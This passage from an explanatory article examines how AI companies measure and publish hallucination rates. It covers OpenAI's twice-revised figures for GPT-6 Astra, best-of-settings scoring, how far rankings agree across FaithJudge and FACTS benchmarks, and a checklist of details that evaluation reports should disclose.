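The choice of prompts can also exaggerate progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026) each have a hallucination section with a single subsection, on cases flagged by users. Real complaints are a sensible source of test prompts, but some earlier model failed on each of them. Suppose two models each make mistakes on 10% of all prompts, independently of each other. If a company builds a test from the first model's mistakes, the second will fail only about 10% of it, while the first will probably fail much more. The second model will then look much better, although the two are equally reliable.

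### A rate that changed twice in two days

OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it published for Astra twice within about a day of the launch. Archived copies of the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026), show that it first gave 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About three hours later it gave 2% and 9.4%, and by the following evening it again gave 4.2% and 12.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, the software around the model and the run, and that its fixes were meant to give the best estimate of how the available models perform.

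An error of a few points is large for a rate this low. Astra had 66% fewer hallucinations than Sol according to the first figures and 79% fewer according to the second. Chance could explain a fall from 4.2% to 2% only if the test had about 475 prompts or fewer. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card doesn't give the number of test items. Both models' rates fell in the same update and rose again together, which suggests a change in the test or its scoring.

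The launch post also includes the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." If this applies to the hallucination test, the published rate is the best result from several reasoning settings. Picking the best result makes a model look better even if the settings make no difference. For example, if the true rate is 4.2% at each of five settings and the company tests each on a separate sample of 500 prompts, the lowest of the five results would be about 3.2% on average. A competitor with the same true rate would seem worse if it published its average result.

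### Whether rankings survive

A model that beats another on one leaderboard might usually beat it on others, even if the rates can't be compared. The evidence is strongest when only the judge changes. When three judges scored the same 511 tasks for FaithJudge, o3-mini's hallucination rate ranged from 5.7% to 18.4%, but Llama 4 Maverick ranked last every time.

Tamber and colleagues compared FaithJudge and Vectara's old leaderboard with FaithBench's human ranking of ten models. FaithJudge ordered 6 of the 45 pairs of models differently from the human ranking, and the old leaderboard ordered 16 differently. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, is therefore 0.73 for FaithJudge and 0.29 for the old leaderboard. A random ranking would match the human ranking at least as well as the old leaderboard did about one time in seven.

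Changing the task or the documents reduces comparability more, even with the same judge. Tamber and colleagues' counts for 12 models give these rank correlations between the four sets of tasks in FaithJudge.

| Tasks compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| FaithBench summaries and descriptions of data | 0.85 |
| RAGTruth summaries and answers to questions | 0.67 |
| FaithBench summaries and answers to questions | 0.44 |
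| Answers to questions and descriptions of data | 0.33 |
| FaithBench summaries and RAGTruth summaries | 0.29 |
| RAGTruth summaries and descriptions of data | 0.14 |

The correlation between the two sets of summaries is only 0.29, even though both involve news-like articles and o3-mini judged them all. Chance lowers some of these correlations, because the models differ by only a few responses on the RAGTruth tasks. Still, a company choosing a summarizer couldn't safely assume that the best model on one collection of articles would be the best on another.

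In the FACTS suite, Grounding scores correlate only weakly with scores on the memory and search tests, but their correlation with Multimodal scores is 0.54. Multimodal may draw on some of the same abilities as Grounding because it also gives the model material to describe, in this case an image, but fifteen models are too few to be sure.

The ranking of three GPT-5 generations is partly consistent across the table's rows. The first three rows are OpenAI's own figures for the Thinking versions, as the two secondary sources report them. The last row is the share of responses that failed on FACTS Grounding.

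| Measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rate, probably without browsing | 16.8% | 12.7% | 10.9% |
| Responses with a major error, probably with browsing | 7.3% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| Incorrect claims | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| FACTS Grounding failures | 30.4% | 50.0% | 23.8% |

GPT-5.2 has the lowest rate in every row, which is fairly good evidence that it was more reliable than its predecessors. GPT-5.1 does better than GPT-5 in the first row but worse in the other three. It trails GPT-5 by almost 20 points on FACTS Grounding and also scored lower on the other three FACTS tests. Google's table lists the model only as "GPT 5.1", without a reasoning setting, so the setting may explain some of the difference. Whether GPT-5.1 looks like an improvement over GPT-5 therefore depends on which row a reader sees.

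### What a report should include

Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that scores often shift in the last days before a launch because the model, its settings and the grading are still changing. He would like companies to report what changed in the assessment whenever they revise a score.

| Detail | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Model version, reasoning setting, and whether the test used the app or the API | Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 58 responses in one test and 16 in another under the same label. |
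| Whether the model could search the web | GPT-5.2's rate was 10.9% in one report and 5.8% in another, probably because of browsing. |
| Number of prompts and how the company chose them | Outsiders can't tell whether chance explains a change in Astra's rate, or whether the prompts favour newer models. |
| Definition of a hallucination, and what the rate is a share of | GPT-5.2 had errors in 0.8% of claims but 5.8% of responses. |
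| Judge, judging prompt and error rates against human labels | New judges lowered the FACTS score of the same responses by 15.6 points. |
| Number of runs, and whether the score is the average or the best | The best of five equally good settings could turn a 4.2% rate into 3.2%. |
| Actual rates as well as relative changes | "52.5% fewer" could describe a fall from 40% or from 2%. |
| Dated list of corrections | Two people who quoted Astra's rate a few hours apart could have given 4.2% and 2%. |

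Publishing the responses and the judge's verdicts, as Vectara does for FaithJudge, would help even more. Outsiders could then recount the errors by claim or by response, try another judge and check some of the verdicts themselves. Privacy sometimes prevents companies from publishing real users' conversations, but they could run the same model on a public set of prompts and publish those responses instead.
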